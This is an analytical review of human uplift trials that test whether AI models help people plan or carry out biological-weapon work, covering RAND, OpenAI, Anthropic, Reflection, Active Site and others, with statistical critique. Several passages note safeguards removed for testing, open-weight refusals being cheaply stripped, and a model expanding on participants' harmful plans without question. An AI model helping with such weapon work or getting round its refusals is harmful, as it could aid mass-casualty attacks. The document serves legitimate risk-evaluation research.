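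OpenAI also gave an argument against its own Bonferroni correction. It wrote that false negatives may be much worse than false positives when testing whether a model is dangerous. The correction reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

With the stricter threshold, a trial of this size could reliably detect only very large effects. With 25 people per arm, a single one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). At a threshold of 0.001, the true difference has to be nearly 1.2 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 at the stricter threshold, OpenAI would have needed about 65 people per arm.

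OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its chosen threshold for increased concern. On one task, one of the 25 experts in the control group reached that score, compared with four of the 25 experts with GPT-4. Marcus read this as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. The risk ratio is 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 33. If 4% of controls reach the threshold, the true share with GPT-4 would have to be more than a third for a trial this small to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

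Whichever test is right, nobody knows how much 0.88 points of accuracy would help an attacker. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. It also found that detailed instructions were easier to find online than it had expected. Such attacks are still rare, which OpenAI took as a sign that laboratory access and expertise are more likely to be the main obstacles.

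### Walsh's critique and the possible replies

Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the conclusions of both trials were overstated. He pointed out that RAND had studied planning but drew a conclusion about the risk of attacks, and that OpenAI had studied access to information but drew one about creating biological threats. Mouton and colleagues had acknowledged that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and OpenAI that information alone is not enough to create a threat. But Walsh's criticism does apply to Mouton and colleagues' conclusion that attack planning lay beyond the capabilities of the models of the time, because a comparison of 12 teams cannot establish that.

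He also noted that the same differences might have been statistically significant with more participants. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's trial, although the company had a reason to keep it small, since each additional participant is another person who has learned about creating biological threats. The criticism applies less well to RAND's trial, because the same scores in a much larger trial would have been significant evidence that the models made the plans worse.

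Walsh's objection to turning text into numbers is harder to answer. Two plans with the same score may fail for different reasons, and knowing those reasons would help people decide what to guard against. Mouton and colleagues agreed, and suggested splitting the two feasibility scores into finer parts. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the task, however good they were. OpenAI argued that someone who fails at a basic step cannot complete the steps that follow. That is a reasonable model of someone who follows written instructions blindly, but it loses information about uplift, because a participant who got the first step wrong would show no gain even if GPT-4 had helped with everything after it.

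Walsh questioned whether the results generalize. He complained that RAND did not name its models, so no one can relate the result to a model's characteristics. He also said that OpenAI used only one threat scenario, but this seems mistaken, because its five tasks dealt with different agents and processes. The tasks' weakness is instead that participants did not have to make the stages fit together, so the trial could not show whether GPT-4 helps people write a coherent plan.

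More than a year later, Peppin and colleagues still cited both trials in concluding that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack by giving people access to information. Two small trials of 2023 models are too little evidence for that conclusion. In the same year, RAND itself published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, by Brent and McKelvey (2025), whose title states the opposite conclusion about newer models. The two null results are also less independent than they appear. Peppin and colleagues noted that Gryphon Scientific took part in most of the studies they reviewed. It supplied 18 participants and two of the eight judges for RAND's trial, and for OpenAI's it wrote the tasks and scoring rubrics and provided an expert to grade the answers.

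### What a judge of plans can see

A judge can check whether the steps in a plan are correct, whether any are missing, and whether the attackers in the scenario could afford them. Experts seem to do this fairly consistently, and RAND's judges broadly agreed about most plans before they met. But judges who agree can still all be wrong, and because nobody carries out the plans, they never learn which of their ratings were mistaken. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial at Amazon that handled disagreement more carefully, bringing in an extra expert if two ratings were at least three points apart on an 11-point scale. The paper still describes such ratings as "projective rather than empirically grounded".

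The scoring scales can be imprecise. On RAND's scale, a 6 meant that a plan had "only minor flaws", a 7 that it was "free from significant flaws", and an 8 that it "lacks major flaws". A plan with a few minor flaws fits all three descriptions. The overlap mattered little in 2024 because no plan scored 6 or higher for viability, but plans made with better models would score in that range. Averaging the scores also treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8, and nobody knows how much either step changes the chance that an attack succeeds.

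Judges may also give higher scores to better-written answers. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 gave longer answers with more relevant details, and suspected that people who search the internet often don't write down everything they find. Some of the gain in completeness may therefore reflect more thorough note-taking. OpenAI blinded its graders to which answers came from the GPT-4 arm, although a long, orderly list can reveal that a chatbot helped write it. Mouton and colleagues do not mention blinding in their report.

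A judge also cannot tell whether the author of a plan understands it. Someone who copied a step from a chatbot may write the same sentence as someone who worked it out, but is less likely to notice when the step goes wrong.

Paskov and colleagues, including Ella Guest of the RAND trial, say that outcome measures threaten validity when they capture only some of the relevant pathways. A written plan has this problem because participants finish it before the practical work begins, so its score leaves out any help a chatbot would give in the laboratory.

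## Planning, protocol and question trials since 2025

Since 2025, most computer-based trials with an internet-only control group have found that AI helps, often by a factor of two or more. The models were better than those of 2023, and developers often removed their safeguards, so participants lost less time to refusals than RAND's teams had. But experts who checked the participants' plans and protocols for errors found serious ones even in the best work.

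### Better protocols that would still fail

Anthropic describes trials of its Claude models in system cards, the technical documents it publishes with the models. In its trial of Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, summarizes the design. Controls had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the controls.

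Anthropic gave later participants a more specialized task. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defense, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a particular virus. The rubric was worth 96 points and included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure. In the trial of Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the ten people with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the eleven controls.

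Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Twelve people had that model, ten had Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. The Mythos Preview group earned about 64% of the points on average and the controls about 37%. Anthropic calls the difference significant.

Protocols written with Mythos Preview still had 4.3 critical failures on average, and the best had two. No participant in any arm wrote a complete protocol. The model therefore raised scores substantially, but a risk ratio for writing a workable protocol can't be calculated because nobody in any arm succeeded. With only 12 people in the Mythos Preview group, the true success rate with the model could still be as high as about 22%.

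Which outcome is the better guide to danger depends on whether an attacker would notice the remaining errors in the laboratory and fix them. If so, a protocol with two critical failures is much closer to working than one with seven. If not, both are equally useless. The participants had no laboratory, so nobody knows which of their errors they would have caught. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap, because the work is difficult for experts too.

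Critical failures did not fall steadily as the models improved. They averaged 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the others had three, which may explain some of the difference. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be chance. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 are easier to compare because both groups had three days.

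Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times without a human participant but with a wider set of tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists' 4.3, and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the protocols that people wrote with the model. The biologists therefore seem to have added little to what the model could do alone, which makes the trial a poor guide to how much they learned.

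In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models also helped people without a scientific background write protocols for viral recovery. Those who used the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If each participant wrote one protocol, an interval that narrow would require at least 260 participants, far more than in any of Anthropic's trials.

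The institute, a government body that tests AI systems, scores AI-written protocols for feasibility on a 10-point scale. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. The institute also carried out selected protocols in a wet lab to verify the scores, a check that RAND's and OpenAI's graders could not make in 2024.

Non-experts wrote feasible protocols with models from 2025 or earlier, but PhD biologists with a 2026 model never wrote a complete one. The most likely explanation is that the tasks and standards differ. Anthropic chose a virus that is difficult to produce. "Feasible" in the institute's study may also be a lower standard than "no critical failures" in Anthropic's, because a protocol can include every essential component and still get one of them wrong.

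### Trials in which everyone has a model

Developers also use the term "uplift trial" for exercises in which every participant has a model. In another test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

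All ten participants had the model, so the graders had to judge from the finished plans how much it had helped. The system card says Anthropic measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, but no participant worked with only those tools. The result is therefore better evidence about the quality of the plans than about uplift.

Participants' own estimates of uplift cannot replace a control group. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview in a separate red-team exercise independently concluded that it helps most with subjects the user knows little about. One of them warned that they may have this impression partly because it is hard to spot errors outside one's own field.

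For Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic ran one trial with a control group and one without. In the controlled trial, ten PhD chemists worked separately on plans involving novel chemical agents, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" but gives no scores for either group. If it means statistical significance, a standard rank-based test would require the chemists with the model to outscore those without it in at least 20 of the 21 possible pairings. If it means that the uplift was large, three controls are too few to estimate its size.

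In the other trial, each of five teams had a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but all of their plans had critical gaps.

Anthropic also used a harmless task to test whether Mythos 5 could replace specialist knowledge. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in language models and given 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this to suggest that access to the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". That conclusion assumes the specialists would have done better without the model, which the trial did not test because every team had access to it.

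When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the specialists did marginally better, although the graders could not reliably tell which submissions were theirs. The graders of the earlier exercise estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In the later one, seven of nine participants said that they could not have completed the task without the model. These guesses may be right, but neither exercise had a control group to test them.

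The Mythos 5.1 card reports no internet-only group for any of its exercises. According to the card, Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This reasoning has some merit, since Anthropic already assumes that Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applies safeguards accordingly. Another trial confirming that help would change little. Anthropic has yet to settle whether the model can replace world-leading specialists, and a comparison with internet users would not answer that question.

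Outsiders get less information as the models become more capable. Anthropic reported uplift as a multiple for Opus 4.5 and published counts of critical failures for Mythos Preview, but it described the result of the controlled trial for Mythos 5 only in words. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, urged the company to scale up its human-run evaluations.

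Most developers had published even less by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. It did not count OpenAI's 2024 trial, presumably because it was looking at newer models.

Reflection AI, a newer developer, published the *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026 with the release of Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. The report describes a trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Twenty people with no scientific education and no study beyond undergraduate level had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known, dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other resources.

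Kimi K3 is a sensible comparison for a company deciding whether to release an open model, because would-be attackers can already download it. Reflection wanted to know whether Beam would add to the existing danger. On a rubric with 14 weighted items and extra credit for progress through the stages in order, the Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group 6.6. But nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been 1.1.

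Reflection concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group working without a model and its groups were very small. The company also gave too little attention to the score of 56. If one untrained person in ten can get that far in five hours, the median of zero is not very reassuring, because an attack needs only one capable person or group.

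Beam's low score may also reflect its refusals more than its knowledge. On a written test about handling human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 60%, but in a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests and Kimi K3 no more than 36%. Reflection does not say that it removed Beam's refusals for the human trial. This matters for an open-weight model because, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, people can cheaply remove its trained refusals.

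### Can novices get the answers out of a model?

Language models now outperform experts on many written biology tests. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems in laboratory work. That improvement helps novices only if they can get the right answers from the model and recognize that they are right.

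*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The study used eight sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions to a design exercise lasting up to 13 hours. The AI group could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4. The control group could use the internet, with a search setting that hid AI-written summaries.

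Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5% for controls and just over 17% for novices with AI, who were therefore still wrong more than four times out of five. Those percentages give a ratio of about 3.5. The 4.16 figure is consistent with an odds ratio, which is how the paper labels the interval, so "about three and a half times as accurate" would be a fairer description.

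The gain varied widely between tasks:

- On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it.
- On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41% and 10%.
- The largest gap, 78% against 17%, came from a coding task that only 15 people attempted.
- On the 13-hour design exercise, the AI group scored slightly lower than the controls, 53% against 58%.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the design exercise showed no uplift because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants only had to interpret it. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding information. But some models also refused to help with this exercise, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

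With AI, the novices beat the experts' average on three of the four sets for which the study had expert scores. One of the three was the virology test, on which experts scored 22%. The comparison favors the novices, though, because they had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes.

Models working alone often did better still. On a test of molecular biology methods, they scored 49%, novices with AI 25% and experts 33%. Most participants (83%) tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, but they often seem to have trusted the wrong answer or asked the wrong question. Novices with AI outscored the best model alone only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, by 28% to 21%. Some participants had found these questions and their answers online,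 so this result is weak evidence that people improve on the models.

The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and controls about 35%. Being wrong more than half the time when certain would be a serious handicap for someone planning dangerous work, but a test that counts only correct answers doesn't measure it.

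The precision of the overall estimate is hard to judge from its interval alone. Ten people without a science or engineering background did all the question-based sets, six of the eight in total. They alternated between working with and without AI rather than being randomly assigned. This has the advantage of comparing people with themselves, but the results for these sets still depend on ten individuals. The other 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and design tasks and were each randomly assigned to one arm.

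Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. They inferred this from written comments, in which participants may not have mentioned every obstacle.

### Why the multiples cannot be ranked

The published results look as if someone could sort them from the smallest multiple to the largest.

| Trial | Participants and time | Comparison | What the graders scored | Result |
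|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group, up to two days | Internet alone | Points for an acquisition plan | About 2.5 times the controls' score |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 biologists with AI, 11 without, 16 hours | Internet alone | Points for a virus protocol | 1.97 times the controls' score; 5.6 critical failures on average with AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 biologists with AI, 6 without, 16 hours | Internet alone | Points for a virus protocol | 64% against 37%; at least two critical failures in every protocol written with it |
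| Claude Mythos 5 | 7 chemists with AI, 3 without | Internet alone | Plans involving novel chemical agents | "Significant uplift", no scores |
| Beam | 10 novices per model, five hours | Kimi K3 | Points for a virus plan | 0.4 against 6.6; most people scored zero |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, up to 13 hours per task | Internet alone | Accuracy on eight task sets | About 5% to just over 17%; odds ratio 4.16 |
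| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Internet alone | Whether a protocol was feasible | Odds ratio 4.7 |

The most basic problem is that the multiples are different statistics. Anthropic divides one average score by another, while the UK AI Security Institute compares odds. An odds ratio of 4.7 could mean that the share of feasible protocols rose from 5% to about 20%, a fourfold increase, or from 40% to about 76%, which is less than double.

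A high control score also limits the possible multiple. The controls in the Mythos Preview trial earned 37% of the points, so even perfect protocols would have produced a multiple of only 2.7. The controls in Zhang and colleagues' study were right about 5% of the time, so the multiple could have reached about 20. Which trial shows the larger improvement can also depend on the statistic. Zhang and colleagues' novices improved by a larger factor than Anthropic's biologists (about 3.5 versus 1.7), but the biologists gained more percentage points (27 versus about 12) and closed more of the gap between the controls' score and a perfect one (43% versus about 13%).

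The multiple also depends on how many easy points a rubric contains. Suppose that a fifth of the points in the virus protocol trial went to items that everyone got right. If Anthropic dropped those items and rescaled the rest, the same protocols would score about 21% and 55% instead of 37% and 64%, and the multiple would rise from 1.7 to 2.6.

Comparing even Anthropic's two multiples for the virus protocol is misleading, because each trial had its own control group. The multiple fell from 1.97 with Opus 4.5 to 1.7 with Mythos Preview, which makes the newer model look less helpful, although people using it averaged fewer critical failures (4.3, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5). The later control group had only six people. If they had averaged 30% instead of 37%, the multiple for Mythos Preview would have been 2.1.

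A very low score in the comparison group causes the opposite problem. Kimi K3's users scored 16.5 times as high as Beam's, by far the largest ratio in the table, but that ratio depends mainly on one person's work. It also compares two models, so it doesn't show how either compares with the internet.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer ratios because they have no units, but a ratio can still depend on the task, the rubric and the people in the control group. To find out whether newer models help more, researchers would do better to keep the task and rubric fixed, recruit people for all the arms together, and publish every arm's scores and errors. Anthropic came closest to this design when it gave the same virus task to people with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 or only the internet, all with 16 hours over three days.

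## Trials in working laboratories

In a laboratory trial, researchers can measure whether a participant's cells are alive or whether a piece of DNA has the right sequence, so nobody has to judge whether a written protocol would work. Such trials take months to prepare, and few exist. Hong and colleagues found that earlier trials had ten or fewer participants, lasted only a short time, or both.

### The Los Alamos pilot

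Romero-Severson and colleagues ran one of these small studies at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly assigned five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five to use only the internet. The task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Each attempt took three days, and everyone could try twice.

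On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five controls. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three, which the paper's text gives as the numbers who completed the task. But the researchers had defined success as detecting the protein in the final sample, and according to their table they detected it for only three people with o1 and two controls. One person in each group completed every stage but had no detectable protein.

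A difference of one person is not evidence of uplift. If five of the ten were going to succeed with or without o1, chance alone would put at least three of them in the o1 group half the time. With groups of five, even a one-sided test for benefit would reach statistical significance only if the groups differed by at least four people.

Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, for instance by helping them write another prompt, so that everyone could attempt as much of the procedure as possible. This let the researchers see where people struggled at each stage, but they could not tell whether o1 or the internet would have been enough to get someone past an obstacle without the expert. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that this makes the controls' success rate unreliable.

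They describe their results as consistent with uplift, but the results are equally consistent with no uplift. They also argue that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people differ so much and the outcomes are so hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use an AI system and where they go wrong. Some of their observations support this approach. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, the model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. People who used o1 said that its long answers slowed them down. A success rate would not have revealed either problem. But differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants, and even a detailed description of how people use AI can't show whether it helps more of them succeed.

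Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend choosing a task that very few controls can complete, since a task that most people manage without AI leaves little room for uplift. The much larger Active Site trial used a task that very few controls could complete, but this caused a different problem.

### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial for Active Site, a US research nonprofit, between June 26 and August 22, 2025. The 153 participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

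There were five tasks:

- using a micropipette (a tool for measuring tiny volumes of liquid) accurately
- cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, which means assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample

Together, these tasks model the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. For safety, the researchers kept the tasks separate and used harmless materials, so nobody carried out the whole process. Completing the "core sequence" therefore meant passing three tests of skill, which is easier than making a virus from scratch.

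Participants received goals but no instructions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out what to use and how. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, but staff gave them no technical help.

The 76 controls could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and similar resources, but the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network. The 77 people in the AI arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available to them in August, so they had better help later in the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before the random assignment.

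Two coordinators collected the samples from both arms and shuffled them together before the assessors saw them. The criteria for success were mostly numerical, such as the percentage of cells alive, which left the assessors little room for judgement. These precautions are valuable because the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the design.

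| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (primary outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
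| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The P-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. The value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

AI seems most likely to have helped with cell culture. Over the length of the study, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average, and they typically needed three attempts instead of four. The one-sided P-value of 0.059 is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but a two-sided test, which also allows for AI making success less likely, would give roughly 0.1. The odds of success at cell culture were about 1.8 times as high with AI access, similar to the 1.9 times associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test.

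More than half of the controls managed cell culture with only the internet. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be hard for novices because it depends on tacit knowledge. The AI arm did slightly worse than the controls at cloning, even though cloning depends more on analysing DNA sequences, which sounds better suited to a language model. Models often gave participants the wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials.

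Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to think it was helping them less, while the controls became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Everyone assigned, or everyone who attended

Hong and colleagues' main analysis counts all participants in the arm they were randomly assigned to, including two people who left the AI arm within 48 hours without using a model. Their "per-protocol" analysis counts only the 128 people, 64 in each arm, who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

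Counting only regular attenders makes no real difference to the primary outcome, because all nine people who completed the core sequence had attended regularly. The cell culture result, however, becomes statistically significant, with 79.7% of regular attenders succeeding with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025).

It is reasonable to focus on the regular attenders, since an attacker who gives up after a week is not much of a threat. But random assignment balanced the arms among the original 153 people, and that balance may not hold among the 128 who stayed, because people decided whether to keep coming after they knew which arm they were in and how well the work was going. If struggling participants tended to quit the AI arm but stay in the control arm, perhaps for the pay, the remaining AI users would look more successful even if AI did nothing. Any bias is probably small, since the numbers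 excluded were almost the same (13 with AI and 12 without), but different kinds of people could still have left each arm.

The researchers tested four tasks separately, not counting micropipetting, which gave them several chances to find a significant result. They did not lower the significance threshold to account for this, on the grounds that each task is a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a P-value below 0.0125, which the cell culture result does not meet in either analysis. The faster completion times make it more plausible that AI helped with cell culture, but another trial would need to confirm it.

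### Pooling the tasks and counting the steps

Nine successes are too few to conclude much about the core sequence, so after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues built statistical models that combined the evidence from all five tasks. Their preferred model allows for differences in participants' skill. It also assumes that AI has related effects on different tasks, so a clear result on one task can make an uncertain estimate for another more precise.

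This model estimates that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The upper limit happens to match the one for the primary outcome in the table, but the pooled estimate is for a typical single task, while the primary outcome is passing all three core tasks.

For the core sequence, the same model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), even though the AI arm did slightly worse than the controls. The model in effect treats that shortfall as chance, because people with AI did better on four of the five tasks. This is reasonable if the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for another. But one of the five was micropipetting, a warm-up that about 80% of people passed with or without AI, and five tasks provide little evidence about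 a typical task.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. (Active Site's public summary gives the count as 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task depend on each other. If AI only encouraged more people to start, the AI arm would tend to stay ahead at the later steps too.

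Another analysis avoids most of this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached in each task. It estimates a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. These estimates still rely on the researchers' record of who passed each step, which seems to include some people who should not have passed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of the 56 AI users recorded as passing one step of the cloning task had used the wrong materials in their last attempt.

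Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had also registered a "milestone" for each task to measure partial progress. Of the four milestones after micropipetting, the AI arm was ahead on three, though not significantly, and the arms were level at 13% on virus production. More people with AI met the final criterion for virus production (18%) than reached its milestone. The two used different measurements, and after the trial the researchers lowered the final threshold to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to meet it. They did this before they knew who was in which arm, so it should not have favored either.

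Analyses chosen after the fact deserve less weight than the primary outcome, because nobody knows which ones the researchers would have reported if the data had looked different. Even honest researchers may respond to a disappointing main result by trying more sensitive analyses and stopping once one shows an effect. With this many tasks, steps and possible statistical models, there was a good chance that at least one analysis would favor AI.

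Hong and colleagues reduced these worries by labelling the pooled analysis as post hoc, publishing their code, and showing that three other statistical models gave broadly similar overall estimates. The pooled figure is probably the best available guess about how much mid-2025 AI models helped novices in the laboratory. However, its interval includes the possibility of no effect, and a new trial should test it.

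### What the trial could have detected

The researchers based the size of the trial on pilot simulations in which 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of people with AI completed the core sequence. With about 75 people in each arm, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

The researchers had assumed that 53% of controls would succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. But they had also assumed that 58.5% would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, and the actual rates were 18% and 12%. As a result, only 5 of the 76 controls completed the core sequence.

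A low success rate makes a trial much less able to detect uplift. Five of the 76 controls (6.6%) completed the sequence, which is odds of 5 to 71, or about 0.07. If AI doubled those odds to 0.14, the success rate would rise to about 12.3%, and roughly nine or ten of the 77 people in the AI arm would complete the sequence. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and about 73% power to detect a tripling.

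The trial's statistical power may have been even lower than 36%. Because so few people succeeded, the researchers used Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative than the test they had originally planned. With five successes among the controls, the AI arm would have needed at least 13 for a significant result. With this test, the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds is about 24%. Raising it to 80% would have required around 350 people in each arm.

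The AI arm's poor result also does not rule out a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds, the AI arm would still have had about a 13% chance of doing no better than the controls.

Romero-Severson and colleagues advise choosing a task that few controls can complete. Such a task leaves plenty of room for uplift, but if most people with AI fail too, researchers have very few successes to compare. A trial of the same size would be roughly twice as likely to detect a doubling of the odds on a task like cell culture, which about half of the controls completed. Uplift on cell culture alone would alarm few people, though, so designers have to choose between a task that matters more and one that would give a clearer result.

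The trial's 95% interval for the difference in completing the core sequence runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. This rules out a gain close to the 21.6 points the researchers had planned for, and also the smaller gain outside forecasters had expected. The true success rate for people like these, with these models and eight weeks to work, is probably below 13%.

But doubling the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would be a gain of 6.6 percentage points, just inside the interval. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, which is fair only if a doubling does not count as substantial. Someone worried about rare but catastrophic misuse might well consider it substantial.

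The result also depends on how well the participants used the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. In a commentary published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors warns that such trials may understate what a model can do in the real world, because users take time to learn to use it and other developers may build better tools on top of it. According to the commentary, the trial is still useful as a baseline. Experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI, and researchers can now compare future trials with the control group's result.

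### The UK AI Security Institute's unpublished studies

The UK AI Security Institute reported more worrying results, but gave almost no detail. In its December 2025 report, the institute said that novices in its own studies completed difficult laboratory work with the help of a language model, and that those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. The institute presents this as evidence that models' skill at answering troubleshooting questions makes them useful in the laboratory.

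The report does not say how many people took part, what the tasks were, which models they used or how many succeeded. It also doesn't say whether there was a control group or, if there was, how it performed. The institute said it hoped to publish more of this research.

Without these details, the statement is hard to use as evidence of uplift. In the Active Site trial, four novices completed the core sequence with AI and five without it, so successes with AI are not enough to show that AI helped.

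The link between use and success is also difficult to interpret. More motivated people may use a model more and also work harder at the bench. People whose experiments are going well may have more reason to keep asking about the next step, while people who are stuck may ask the most questions. Researchers would have to randomly assign different amounts of access to find out whether more use causes more success.

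Active Site found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture. Heavier users were somewhat more likely to succeed, with an odds ratio of 1.39 for each standard deviation of use, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. The interval is too wide to support that conclusion, and the result does not contradict the institute's finding.

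### Newer models and more skilled participants

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested a model from 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still relied on the Active Site trial for its evidence about uplift in laboratory tasks. By then the trial's models were more than a year old, and developers had released far more capable ones. Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial as models and users improve, and suggests extending the method to PhD students and practical skills such as chemical synthesis.

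There also appears to be no published laboratory trial with experts, and the Active Site result may not apply to them. Experts start with many of the practical skills that novices lack, and they may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. They might gain less from AI because they already know more, or gain more because they can make better use of what it tells them.

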